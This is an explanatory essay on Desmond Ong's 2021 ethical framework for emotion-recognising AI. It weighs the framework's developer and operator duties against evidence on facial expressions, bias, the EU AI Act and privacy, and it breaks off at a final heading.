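# Desmond Ong's ethical framework for affectively-aware artificial intelligence

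## What did Ong propose, and why in 2021?

In July 2021 the psychologist Desmond Ong published *An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, which covers AI that recognises people's emotions. It divides responsibility between those who build such a system and those who deploy it. The builders must show, as far as they can, that the system works and that it benefits the people whose emotions it reads more than it harms them. Ong calls this duty Provable Beneficence. The deployers must use the system and the data it gathers only for a stated purpose, and with care, consent and monitoring, which he calls Responsible Stewardship. He calls the two duties "pillars" because ethical use needs both.

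In 2021, Ong was an assistant professor of information systems and analytics at the National University of Singapore. He is a computational cognitive psychologist, and in much of his earlier research he modelled how people work out what others feel. Researchers in his field, affective computing, build systems that recognise, interpret, simulate or influence emotion. He presented the framework that September at the field's main conference, the International Conference on Affective Computing and Intelligent Interaction (ACII), and won the best paper award.

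### What prompted the paper

Employers and schools were already using emotion recognition by then. NUS Computing's *An AI that can read your emotions?* (2022), a feature on the framework from Ong's own university, reports that firms including Amazon, JP Morgan and Unilever began asking job applicants to film themselves answering set questions. Software scanned their faces and eye movements for signs of traits such as empathy and dependability. Other organisations monitored workers' emotions or students' attentiveness.

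A backlash followed. Illinois passed a law on AI video interviews in 2019, and HireVue, a leading seller of such interviews, stopped analyzing facial expressions. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the social effects of AI, went further, calling in its 2019 report for a ban on emotion recognition in decisions that affect people's lives and opportunities.

Affective computing researchers bore some responsibility for this because their work had made the products possible. At the September 2019 ACII meeting, they held their first town hall on problematic applications, and they chose "Ethical Affective Computing" as the theme for 2021.

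Ong opens his paper with two talks given between those two meetings. In February 2020, two invited speakers at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) brought up affective computing and drew opposite conclusions. The computer scientist Henry Kautz warned of AI that infers moods, beliefs and intentions from data, because a state could use it to find and suppress dissidents. Thirty-six hours later Stuart Russell, also a computer scientist, argued that AI must be able to infer emotions if its goals are ever to match human goals, and that without such a match nobody can prove an AI system safe. Ong points out that neither man worked in affective computing. Both talks concerned much the same capability, but they differed in who would receive the AI's inferences about a person and how they would use them. Ong's framework gives a good deal of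 weight to these differences.

Ong found little existing guidance on emotion recognition. When he went back to a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, he counted only 11 that mentioned it and four that discussed it in detail. He also thought his colleagues lacked the kind of professional code that binds doctors and engineers, and told NUS Computing that computer science "just doesn't have that". This is slightly overstated, since his own paper cites the codes of two large engineering and computing bodies. But nobody has to sign either code before writing software, and that seems to be what bothered him. He was more interested in guidelines that companies could act on than in another debate over utilitarianism. He conceded that guidelines have no legal force, but hoped they would settle what the field regards as acceptable, prompt journals and funders to require ethical analysis, and give lawmakers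 something to work from.

### The technology as Ong found it

In 2021, most emotion recognition systems learned from labelled examples. For instance, developers collected photographs of faces, human raters labelled each one with an emotion, and a model learned to sort new photographs into the same categories. There were usually six to eight, commonly including anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The most mature commercial products, such as Affectiva's AffDex and the services of Microsoft and Amazon, analysed still images of faces. University researchers had begun to combine the face with other signals such as the voice, but according to Ong the software on sale still used one kind of signal at a time. None of it used information about the situation the person was in.

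That design depends on a particular view of what emotions are, which developers mostly left unstated. Basic emotion theory holds that emotions are a few distinct natural categories, each recognisable from behaviour. If this is right, a single photograph of a face may well contain enough to identify the emotion, and a short list of labels is enough to classify it. Ong mentions two rival families of theory. Appraisal theories tie an emotion to how a person evaluates what is happening to them. Constructivist theories hold that people assemble emotions out of bodily sensations, the situation and the concepts their culture has given them. On either account, much of the relevant evidence is not in the photograph.

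Ong rejects the assumption that emotions can be read directly from faces, though he does not try to settle the dispute between the theories. Drawing on a 2019 review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, he accepts that the software was good at detecting facial movements but considers the inference from movement to emotion weak. One expression can accompany several emotions, and vice versa. People also control their expressions on purpose, because their job requires a smile or because they are negotiating. To judge what someone feels, an observer needs to know the situation, such as whether the person is watching sport or sitting through a performance review, and ideally something about their goals and past. Voice and posture help narrow the possibilities, but often not enough. Ong advised buyers to treat the output as an incomplete statistical model and to stop thinking of it as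 a "magic crystal ball".

The details about products are out of date. They affect how hard the builder's duty was to meet in 2021, but the division of duties does not depend on them. Ong rests his argument on "the presumed ability of AI to recognize emotions", whatever method the AI uses and however many emotion categories it has.

### Four parties and a shop camera

Ong identifies four stakeholders. The Developer designs, trains and maintains the AI. The Operator deploys it and receives and acts on its output. The Emoter is the person whose emotions the AI reads. The Regulator is the lawmaker or public authority responsible for citizens' welfare.

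Suppose a chain of shops wants to know how customers feel while they queue. A software company (the Developer) trains a model on labelled faces and sells it to the chain (the Operator), which connects it to the cameras above its tills. When a customer (the Emoter) comes to pay, a camera records her face and the model labels her expression "angry". The label goes to the chain, but not to her or, in most cases, to the software company. The chain can combine the label with any data it has collected from her directly, such as the purchases on her loyalty card. It then decides what to do, perhaps opening another till, or lets a second AI system decide. The Regulator takes no part in this process but can set the rules for it.

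The customer may know nothing about it. In Ong's diagram of the information flow, the lines from the AI and the Operator to the Emoter are broken because in general she may be unaware of both. She at least gets a hint from a robot with visible cameras, but none from a system that uses ordinary security cameras.

Ong divides responsibility between the software company and the chain mostly according to what each knows and controls. The company designed the model and is often the only party that can modify it, so Ong makes it responsible for the design and for whether the output means what it is supposed to mean. The chain knows its shops and customers and decides what to do when the software outputs "angry", so it is responsible for proper deployment, data security and those decisions. If nobody divides responsibility in advance, Ong expects each party to blame the other when something goes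 wrong.

The worry is realistic. The legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) foresee the same manoeuvre with systems that score citizens' trustworthiness in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. They expect vendors to blame bad outcomes on the authorities that use the scores, and the authorities to reply that the score never fully determined the decision, and it looks as if no one will be clearly liable. They also found that the draft law had no good answer to a case very close to Ong's, in which one system classifies people by emotion and a separate party later uses the classification to do harm.

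One organization can hold two of the four roles. If the shop chain wrote the software itself, it would be both Developer and Operator and would owe both sets of duties. Ong treats this as a simple special case, which is right as far as duties go, but combining the roles removes a safeguard. He relies on the Operator to demand proof from the Developer before signing a contract, and a company that writes its own software has no outside supplier to question.

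The other combination, in which the Regulator is also the Operator, is harder. It arises when a government runs emotion recognition on public cameras in the name of safety. As Operator, the government will want more data and fewer restrictions, but as Regulator it is supposed to weigh the risk to people's privacy. Ong leaves the balance to a society-wide discussion of what citizens will tolerate, and he expects the answer to vary between societies and over time. This is reasonable for a country where such a discussion can take place, but it offers little to the dissidents in Kautz's example, whose government is both the Operator and their only Regulator.

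### What the paper covers and what it sets aside

Ong uses "affectively-aware AI" to mean AI that recognises people's emotional expressions, from the face, body, language or physiology, and perhaps reasons about them in context. He avoids the more common labels "affective AI" and "emotional AI" because they lead to a philosophical argument about whether a machine could have emotions. He also leaves out AI that expresses emotion, and with it the question of whether such a display deceives people, because recognition made up the vast majority of commercial products at the time and was what the public was worried about.

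The choice also departed from earlier writing on the ethics of the field. In *Ethical issues in affective computing*, a handbook chapter that Ong cites on deception, Cowie observes that this literature had more to say about systems that produce emotion than about systems that perceive it. Moral theorists traditionally judge actions, so writers looked first at what a machine might do to people. Cowie lists avoiding deception among the standing imperatives. Ong was therefore filling a gap, but he dropped a subject that his predecessors considered central.

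The same trade-off shows in his use of "Ethically Aligned Design", a document on AI ethics from a committee of the engineering body IEEE. Its chapter *Affective Computing* is organized by application, with sections on systems that work across cultures, systems that people form intimate relationships with, systems that nudge or deceive, systems that affect human autonomy and flourishing, and systems with synthetic emotions. Each section lists issues and recommendations. For example, the committee recommends explicit consent and extra protection for children when systems nudge people.

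The document addresses specific applications, such as sex robots and nudging apps, and gives less guidance on products it doesn't list. Ong offers his framework as a complement that derives duties from who does what, whatever the application. He adds that his two pillars cover all of the document's general principles. He places human rights, well-being, effectiveness, transparency and accountability under the first, and control over one's data, awareness of misuse and competence under the second. This mapping works well enough for the principles, but not for the chapter's recommendations. A large share of those concern intimacy, manipulation and synthetic emotion, and Ong chose to leave at least synthetic emotion outside his scope.

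### Was the division new?

Ong writes that, to his knowledge, his framework was the first to distinguish the ethical responsibilities of AI developers from those of the people who deploy AI. His wording covers AI in general, and read that way, the claim is wrong.

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2019 by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, had already divided responsibilities between developers and deployers, though only in a sentence each. Developers should build the guidelines' requirements into design and development, and deployers should ensure that the systems they use meet them. In July 2020 the group followed this with a self-assessment checklist, which the European Commission describes as a tool for both developers and deployers. The group therefore drew the distinction two years before Ong's paper but developed it little.

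The European Union's draft AI Act did a great deal more. It dates from 21 April 2021, three months before Ong's paper. The proposal, the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), separates the "provider", who develops a system or has it developed in order to supply it under its own name, from the "user", who uses the system under its own authority for anything beyond personal purposes. (The draft also contains the word "operator", but there it covers providers, users, importers and distributors together, so it should not be confused with Ong's term.)

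For high-risk systems, the provider must maintain quality management, write technical documentation, put the system through a conformity assessment before sale, and correct it if it doesn't meet the requirements. The user must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and suspend use and notify the provider if a risk appears. A rule specific to emotion recognition requires users to inform the people exposed to it. In the shop, the chain therefore has to tell its customers, and Ong assigns it the same task.

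Ong cites neither the guidelines nor the draft Act, which suggests he had missed them. In January 2022 he repeated the claim to NUS Computing without the qualification, in an article that mentions the Act.

More narrowly, Ong may well have been the first in affective computing to work out at length how developers and operators should divide their ethical duties. The IEEE chapter notes in passing that a developer's values may differ from those of the operator or customer, and it makes scattered demands of designers and organisations, but it never sorts the duties by party. Cowie reports a British set of principles for robotics under which it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot, but that requirement leaves open how two parties should share the responsibility.

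Ong also divides responsibility differently from the European Commission's draft. Under the draft, the provider specifies what a high-risk system is for, and a user who changes that purpose legally becomes the provider, replacing the original one. Ong has the Operator define the purpose, since the Operator knows the setting, and he keeps the Developer involved when the setting changes. If the shop chain opened branches in a country whose people barely featured in the training data, it would have to ask the software company for proof that the model works there, and the company would have to help find out.

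## What must developers show before an emotion-reading system is used?

Provable Beneficence requires the Developer to show that a system does the Emoter more good than harm, and to keep that harm to a minimum. Ong asks for a guarantee only "to the best of the Developer's ability", so "provable" means supported by the sort of evidence a drug company gathers before it sells a drug, not by a mathematical proof.

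Only benefits and harms to the Emoter count. If the shop chain with cameras above its tills earns more by reading customers' faces, its extra profit doesn't count. Ong doesn't quite stick to this when he discusses hiring tools. He asks how to weigh the applicant's risks against the employer's benefit, although his own definition excludes the employer.

The Developer can't prove all of this alone, since the benefit depends partly on what the Operator does. But it can at least show that the output means what it is supposed to mean, which Ong treats as a precondition. If the label "angry" has nothing to do with anger, a customer benefits from it only by luck. Even a correct label doesn't guarantee a benefit, because the chain might respond by opening another till or by telling a guard to follow her. Ong divides the Developer's task into four sub-principles: scientific validity, bias minimisation,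 generalisability, and transparency and accountability.

### Validity and the evidence on faces

Scientific validity is the degree to which a system's output reflects the emotion it is meant to measure. Ong considers peer review the best check, but accepts that companies may avoid it to protect trade secrets. He still insists on some independent process, and suggests an internal review panel, an external board or auditor, accreditation, randomised trials, or tests on data the model has not seen. However, an internal panel is hardly independent, and a test on unseen data shows only that the model reproduces its labels, which may be wrong. Of these options, only a randomised trial can show directly whether people end up better off.

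Most of Ong's doubts about validity come from a 2019 review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, which covers research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They asked whether the expected expression appears when people feel the emotion (reliability) and whether it is absent when they don't (specificity). The largest analysis they report pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants. In a typical study, researchers showed people something likely to evoke an emotion, checked what they felt, and measured how their faces moved. The correlation between the strength of the expected expression and the measure of emotion averaged 0.31, ranging from 0.06 to 0.45 across emotions. The expected expression appeared in only 22% of emotional episodes on average, and in 35% for the emotion with the highest rate.

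Software that looks for scowls will therefore miss most angry people. It will also flag some people who aren't angry, because people also scowl when they concentrate, as Barrett points out in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*. It is harder to say how often this will happen, because most of the studies did not report how often an expression appeared without its emotion.

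Even actors don't consistently make the textbook face for an emotion. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, researchers analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 emotions. The actors made the textbook faces with moderate reliability and specificity only for fear, happiness and surprise.

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* provides some evidence on the other side. It reports an analysis of 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, which identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that differentiate emotional experiences. Faces may well carry more information than the six textbook expressions capture. But this does little to support the products Ong was writing about, which sorted faces into a handful of categories, and a pattern found across thousands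 of videos may still not reliably show what one customer is feeling.

Ong may also have overestimated how well software detects facial movements. Barrett and colleagues report that programs agreed with expert human coders more than 90% of the time on posed, well-lit faces seen from the front. When 38 algorithms competed in 2017 on less controlled images, which are closer to what a camera above a till would record, accuracy fell below 83%. On a stricter score that combines missed movements and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, they stayed below 0.65.

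### Bias from the data and from the people who label it

To minimise bias, Ong asks Developers to train on data that represents different groups of people and to choose its labellers carefully. His main evidence comes from *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), for which Rhue ran official portraits of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. The portraits were a clever choice because the players are similar in age, clothing and athleticism, and all look into the camera.

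In an article for The Conversation, *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, Rhue reports results from 400 photographs. On average, Face++ scored black players as twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's service scored them as three times as contemptuous. Face++ gave one pair of players almost identical smile scores, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100, but rated the black player 27% angry and the white player 0.13% angry.

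Face++ showed a consistent bias even after controlling for smiles, as Ong says. He says the same of Microsoft's service, but it rated black players as more contemptuous only when their expressions were ambiguous, and the gap disappeared as the smiles widened. Rhue didn't know what any of the players felt, so the study can't show which scores were wrong. It does show that the services gave different scores to people with similar smiles, which is enough to worry an employer or a job applicant.

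More representative data would solve only part of this problem. Developers often pay untrained people online to label emotions, and Ong worries about distracted workers, language barriers and cultural differences in what emotion words mean. Averaging more ratings removes random mistakes but not a prejudice that most raters share, and a larger dataset may entrench that prejudice.

A simulation in *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition* (2023) supports Ong. Researchers trained models on sets of faces in which they varied the share of one race. Balancing the sets made some difference to performance on each race, but the researchers concluded that balance alone could not correct for biased labels. Developers therefore need trained labellers as well as balanced data.

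### A population that the Developer never tested

Generalisability means that a model works on people and situations outside its training data. Ong sees a conflict of incentives, because adding more varied faces to that data, especially from minorities, will probably lower a model's accuracy in the short term, and Developers compete on accuracy. He asks them to accept the drop in order to get a better model later. They should also agree with each Operator on which emotions the application needs to recognise, because a model with only six categories will label every other emotion as one of those six.

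A hypothetical example shows what is at stake. Suppose that 1,000 customers pass the shop's cameras and 50 of them are angry. The system detects 80% of the angry customers, which gives 40 correct flags. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 950, which gives 95 false ones. Only 40 of its 135 flags are right, or about 30%. The Developer could still advertise an accuracy of almost 90%, since the system classifies 895 of the 1,000 people correctly. (A system that never flagged anyone would score 95%.)

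Now suppose the chain opens shops in a country whose people barely appear in the training data. Anger is just as common there and the system detects it just as well, but it wrongly flags 20% of the customers who aren't angry. That produces 190 false flags, so only 40 of the 230 flags, or about 17%, are right. Staff who trust the label will be wrong about five out of six flagged customers, and the Developer's original test results would not have shown this.

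The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common anger is. If 200 of the 1,000 customers were angry and the false-flag rate were 10%, two thirds of the flags would be correct. Calculating this share therefore requires the system's error rates, which the Developer knows how to measure, and an estimate of how many customers are angry, which the chain is more likely to have.

In one of Ong's examples, an Operator wants to use a model in Asia that was trained mostly on white faces. In another, the model was trained on adults in general, and the Operator wants to use it with elderly people. The Operator has to ask for proof that the model works for the new population, but the Developer has no incentive to pay for more testing. Ong therefore wants the Operator to make this demand during contract negotiations and to supply the data for retraining and evaluation. The Developer must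 then work with the Operator until the model is accurate for that population.

This is a sensible division, but it relies on the Operator having bargaining power. A national chain can make a small supplier retest its model, but a single shop renting the same service from a large company cannot. Ong doesn't say what should happen if the Developer refuses or the test goes badly. Since he makes validity a precondition of benefit, it follows that the Operator shouldn't deploy the system in either case.

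Performance can drop much more than in the example. *Emotional analysis using machine learning to detect student frustration*, a guide by the software company Fora Soft, describes a 2026 study of emotion recognition from speech. The model scored 95.83% on clips from speakers in its training data and 48.06% on clips from new speakers.

### Microsoft's withdrawal

In June 2022 Microsoft (2022), a large Developer, announced that its Azure Face service, which other companies could build into their own software, would stop inferring emotional states. It gave three reasons: experts did not agree on a definition of "emotions", inferences from faces did not generalise well across uses, regions and demographic groups, and the capability heightened privacy concerns. Microsoft's companion post, *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, adds that customers could misuse the capability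 to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. The feature closed to new customers on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using it.

The first two reasons are close to Ong's sub-principles of validity and generalisability. They also make it a problem to sell emotion recognition as a general service, because a Developer can't test the model on the right people if it doesn't know who its Operators are or whom they will film.

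The Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* points out that the withdrawal applied only to the Azure Face services, and that Microsoft promised only careful analysis for other emotion-inferring systems. Microsoft also kept the capability for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people. Most people would probably approve of that exception, but it fits awkwardly with Ong's definition because the benefit goes to the blind user, while the Emoter is whoever is in front of the phone.

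### Disclosure, advertising and audits

Under transparency and accountability, Ong asks Developers to disclose how they built a system, what data they used and where the system fails. He recommends two existing formats for this, model cards and datasheets. A model card describes a model's performance and intended uses. A datasheet describes the training data, including how the Developer collected it and who the people in it were.

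He wants the same honesty in advertising. Sellers of medicines and financial products must mention risks, and Ong thinks Regulators should require similar disclosures for emotion recognition, including the demographics of the people in the training data and what they were doing when the data was collected. Alternatively, Developers could restrain themselves, because disappointed customers eventually lose confidence. This seems optimistic, since a company that exaggerates may win the contract before its customers find out.

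Disclosure helps only if somebody checks it, so Ong suggests regular audits. He models them on the face recognition tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to which companies submit their algorithms. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* describes a 2019 round that tested nearly 200 algorithms for demographic differences, using more than 18 million images, and found that accuracy varied widely across groups in most of them.

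NIST does not appear to have built an equivalent for emotion. It has since split the programme into face recognition and face analysis. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) lists benchmarks for matching identities, telling twins apart, spotting manipulated photographs, judging image quality and estimating age, but none for emotion.

The closest equivalent to NIST's testing is in the EU, where the AI Act classes emotion recognition systems as high-risk. In March 2026 the testing company DEKRA announced that it was the first organisation accredited to assess them under the Act, according to Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*. BSI, the British standards body, obtained temporary accreditation for high-risk biometric systems the same month. Both organisations check whether a product meets the law's requirements. They don't run competing products on the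 same hidden images and publish the scores, as NIST does, so a shop chain still can't look up which system makes the fewest mistakes. Fora Soft reports that the EU has moved the high-risk deadlines from August 2026 to December 2027.

Assessment can improve a product, though. Autischer (2026) completed a self-certification of a facial emotion recogniser using a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The first version represented some demographic groups poorly and handled uncertainty badly. The revised version was more accurate, more reliable and fairer across groups. But this was a self-assessment, it concentrated on two of the catalogue's six areas, and the detailed European standards that Developers would need to demonstrate compliance were still incomplete.

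### Proof against what?

NIST can score face recognition because it knows who is in each photograph. Nobody has a comparable set of correct answers for emotions, and this is the most serious objection to Provable Beneficence. Ong says a system's predictions must agree with reality, but it isn't obvious which reality he means. Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, distinguishes the emotion a person feels, the one they are trying to convey and the one others perceive. Suppose a customer is worried about her sick son, smiles at the cashier to be friendly, and strikes him as cheerful. A model trained on strangers' labels will probably label her cheerful too.

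Ong's definition of validity implies that a system should be judged against what the person feels, which is hard to check. Barrett and colleagues found no bodily measurement that reliably identifies an emotion. In anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers mostly ask people how they feel, but people can be unaware of an emotion or unable to put it into words. Barrett and colleagues conclude that studies reporting accuracy actually measure agreement between human judgements.

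Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, argues that better models won't solve this. When many people label the same expression, some of their disagreement disappears as more labellers join, but some remains because the expression is ambiguous. Inoshita argues that nobody can estimate the remaining part well for a single case with a realistic number of labellers, so a model's high confidence is no evidence that it has recovered what one person's emotion means. He infers that the person should have the final say. However, the statistical argument is about what observers perceive, so it doesn't directly show that feelings are unknowable. His conclusion also depends on the premise that a system should not have authority over something it can't recover.

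The best reply is probably that medicine has the same problem with pain. Doctors can't measure pain directly, and patients' reports of it are imperfect, but researchers still test painkillers by randomly assigning patients to a drug or a placebo and comparing what the two groups report. The shop chain could run a similar test without knowing what any particular customer felt. It could switch the system on at randomly chosen times, open another till whenever the system flags anger, and compare waiting times, complaints and customers' own accounts of their visit when the system is on and off. It should also compare the results with those of a simple rule that opens a till whenever the queue is long, since the emotion reading may add nothing.

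Developers can also make smaller claims that they can test, such as "most observers would call this expression angry." Mohammad similarly argues that machines can never infer a person's true emotional state but can sometimes infer enough to be useful, much as a translation program can be useful without understanding the text. Rhue's comparison of similar smiles likewise did not require knowing what the people felt.

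This reply defends the pillar for uses where average results matter and a mistake does little harm. It doesn't help when a decision about one person depends on what that person really feels, as when a guard stops a customer because the software labels her as angry. In those cases a Developer has no good way to supply the proof, so by Ong's own standard the system should not be used.

### What newer models change

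Several of the limits Ong described in 2021 no longer hold. He complained that commercial systems analyzed a single photograph, ignored the situation and could not reason about a person's goals. General-purpose AI models now accept text and images together and reason about both.

Ong helped to test this in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used a language model to help write 1,280 questions around 20 short stories. In one story, Amy applies to two colleges. They varied which college she preferred, whether she believed she could influence the decision or thought it was mostly chance, and what the result was, then asked what she felt. Other questions gave the emotion and asked for a missing fact. The researchers put the questions to 567 people and to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, and counted a model's answer as right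 if it matched the answer most people chose.

On stories like Amy's, individual people matched the majority's choice of emotion 64% of the time and Claude matched it 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In stories about whether an outcome was safe and expected, Claude was better than the average person at inferring the outcome from the emotion (89% against 76%) but worse at inferring whether the character felt safe (61% against 70%). Asking the models to reason step by step raised agreement by about seven percentage points on average. All three models are now old and their successors reason much better, so current models may well score higher.

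But these results are about described situations, and Amy is fictional, so nobody could check the answers against her feelings. The researchers had first used psychological theory to assign emotions to the stories. On the safety stories, these emotions matched the majority's choice only 41% of the time, so the researchers used the majority's choice instead. Half of the questions also included a face, which raised agreement on emotions by about nine points. The faces were computer-generated, with a set expression for each emotion, but Barrett and colleagues found that real people usually don't make the expected face.

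Progress in reading emotion from faces alone looks less impressive. AIMultiple, an industry analyst, tested current models in 2026 on 70 images of facial emotion, and they labelled between 51% and 67% correctly. The best score had not measurably improved in seven months. With so few images, the test could easily have missed a modest gain. A better model may also fail to identify the emotion if the face doesn't show it.

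Newer models use context well, but in a shop somebody still has to supply it. The story about Amy states what she wanted and what happened to her. The camera above the till records a woman frowning in a queue, and perhaps the chain adds her past purchases. A current model could list sensible explanations: she might be angry about the wait, have a headache or be trying to remember her PIN. It would need facts that neither the camera nor her purchase history provides to choose between them. A Developer that builds on such a model must still measure how often it labels a calm customer as angry, and whether it makes that error more often for some groups than others.

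## What do the organisations that use it owe the people it reads?

Ong argues that Operators have a duty of Responsible Stewardship because they gather sensitive information about people and then make decisions about them. He asks them to set a purpose in advance, check whether the results match their intentions, respect privacy and consent, and maintain the quality of their operation.

### Fixing the purpose

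Ong thinks the fixed purpose is the least familiar of these requirements and may matter most. He imagines a bank that starts recording customers' emotions "to better understand our customers" and first uses the data to improve service in its branches. This goes well, but nobody inside the bank supervises further uses, and the bank later tries to predict from the same data which customers are creditworthy. Ong calls this gradual change of use "mission creep". He also mentions that, during the pandemic, critics objected to the use of counter-terrorism tools to trace Covid-19 contacts and the use of contact-tracing data in criminal investigations.

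The bank's new use is wrong for two reasons. Looking anxious in a queue may have nothing to do with repaying a loan, so the prediction may be invalid even if the original use was sound. Customers also agreed to better service, not to a credit check. The bank's aim of understanding its customers made both mistakes easy because it was vague enough to cover almost any use of the data. If the bank had written down a specific aim, such as deciding how many counters to open, somebody would at least have had to notice the change. Ong also wants internal oversight to restrict the data to what the purpose requires, and he asks whether a bank needs to link postcodes to facial expressions to improve its service.

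Lawyers know this idea well, though it may be unfamiliar to computer scientists. Since the 1990s, European data protection law has required organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to reuse it in incompatible ways. Ong adds a scientific reason, which is that a measurement valid for one purpose may be worthless for another.

### Checking what happens in practice

In another of Ong's examples, a school installs software to improve its teaching by detecting pupils' "engagement". Some teachers begin to single out inattentive pupils in front of the class or lower their participation grades. This may unfairly penalise pupils with attention deficits or difficulties at home.

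Here the school never changed its official purpose, and the software may work exactly as the Developer promised. The Developer's proof of validity doesn't protect pupils with attention problems, and more accurate software could make things worse by picking them out more reliably.

Ong asks Operators to keep measuring outcomes and to look for side effects, especially on vulnerable groups. He admits that this can be expensive and that Operators will be tempted to trust the system instead. The school would have to compare grades and punishments before and after installing the software, look separately at pupils with attention problems, and ask pupils how teachers were using it. Ong doesn't say how much harm should lead an Operator to switch a system off. This gap matters because a school that has already paid for the software will probably prefer to keep it and give teachers more guidance.

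Quality assurance requires the Operator to train staff to operate the system, interpret its output and deal with errors. The Operator must also restrict access to the data the system produces and protect it from leaks. Training might have helped in the school, since a teacher who knows that "disengaged" is a guess based on a pupil's face should be slower to lower a grade because of that label.

### Signs, consent and deletion

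Ong's privacy rules depend on where the Emoter is. In a public space, an Operator may be unable to ask each person for consent, so it should display prominent signs. Ong wants signs even for a service robot with visible cameras, but considers them more urgent for security cameras. In a car, at home or on a personal device, people presumably know they are using the AI but may not realise that they are sharing emotional information, so the Operator should ask for explicit consent.

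The Operator should also explain exactly how it will use the data and tell Emoters about any changes to the software. Emoters should have the right to opt out and to have the Operator destroy any data it has already collected from them. The Operator should disclose whether the device processes the data itself or sends it to an outside server.

These rules are much easier to follow on a phone than in a shop. An app can include an opt-out switch, but a customer who sees a sign above the till can opt out only by leaving, unless the chain keeps a till without a camera. If she later asks the chain to delete her data, it has to find her among thousands of unnamed faces, which may require her loyalty card or even face recognition. Ong discusses neither problem. The chain could avoid the second by deleting its recordings within minutes and keeping only the number of angry faces per hour, which is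 all it needs to decide when to open another till.

Ong proposes that organisations employ "consumer advocates" to be responsible for such questions. They would take the Emoter's side and challenge project managers, for instance by asking whether customers had consented to a new use or how the manager would feel in the customers' place. He warns that the job needs careful design so that it doesn't just add red tape.

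The larger danger is that managers will ignore an advocate they employ. European data protection law guards against this by requiring data protection officers to report to the highest level of management and barring employers from dismissing them for doing their job. Ong gives his advocates neither these protections nor a veto. He also admitted to NUS Computing that companies had no incentive to adopt his guidelines.

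### The label is private too

An Operator could follow most of these rules and still reveal a person's most sensitive information. Suppose an employer's app analyses a worker's face on her own phone, deletes the video and sends only the word "depressed" to her manager. The manager has still learned something the worker may not have told her family.

Privacy researchers have mostly overlooked this, according to Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi (2025) in *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms*. They reviewed technical work on the privacy of emotion recognition from 2019 to 2024, and give the number of publications as 61 in their introduction and 62 in their methods. Of the 62, 39 described the input, such as faces, speech or brain recordings, as sensitive, but very few described the inferences about people's emotions that way. Almost all mentioned that the people whose data the systems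 use need protection, but only four described those people's concerns in any depth.

This affects which solutions researchers look for. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the data. Federated learning trains a model across many devices without gathering the recordings in one place. Both protect the recordings, mainly from people who shouldn't have access to them. But in the example above, the threat is the manager, who is supposed to receive the result.

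Ong's rules are better than most in this literature because they cover "emotional information" as well as faces. But his right to deletion applies to "previously-collected data", and an Operator could argue that it generated the label "depressed" rather than collected it. The right should explicitly cover such labels and any decisions or scores based on them.

### People who cannot refuse

Consent protects people only if they can refuse. Ong asks Regulators to pay special attention to hiring, the monitoring of employees and students, and public surveillance, where people are not in a position to opt out.

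Consent may achieve little in hiring. The Illinois law on video interviews requires employers to explain the AI to applicants, obtain their consent and delete the videos on request. But employers don't have to offer another kind of interview to those who refuse, so an applicant who wants the job will probably agree. HireVue did more for applicants when it stopped analysing faces (in 2020, according to NUS Computing), because none of them had to refuse anything. However, the company continued to use software to score applicants' answers.

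Ong leaves open whether the employer's benefit can justify a tool that reads job applicants' emotions. But his definition of beneficence counts only benefits to the Emoter, which implies that the employer's benefit can't justify it, so the remaining question is whether applicants benefit.

Suppose 100 people apply for five jobs. The software may change who gets the jobs but not how many there are, so each applicant who gets a job because of it displaces another. Applicants as a group benefit only if the software treats them more fairly than a human interviewer, finds them more suitable jobs or saves them time. A Developer could try to prove such a benefit, but the evidence on facial expressions makes success unlikely. Ong doesn't specify whether each Emoter must benefit or only Emoters on average. The average is probably the more workable reading, since even a good medicine harms some patients.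 No selection tool would pass if every applicant had to benefit.

His definition is fairly clear when applied to the workplace. A call centre that tracks its employees' anger to rate them doesn't meet the definition, because the tracking benefits the company and mostly harms the employees. A system that warns a driver who is falling asleep could meet it, because it benefits the driver.

Public surveillance is harder because the people on camera are also among those it is meant to protect. Suppose that cameras scan 100,000 travellers, ten of whom are planning violence, and that the software flags eight of the ten and 1% of everyone else. The police have to stop about 1,000 innocent people to find eight dangerous ones. All the travellers may be slightly safer, but those 1,000 bear most of the harm. The average effect could be positive even if the police treated them very badly, so Ong's definition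 needs some limit on what one person may suffer for the benefit of the rest.

Ong could therefore have drawn a firmer conclusion. His definition rules out emotion monitoring that serves only the employer, and it rules out emotion recognition in hiring until somebody proves that applicants benefit. Perhaps he hesitated because the definition also excludes uses that seem acceptable, such as Microsoft's app for blind people.

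### Ban it or regulate it?

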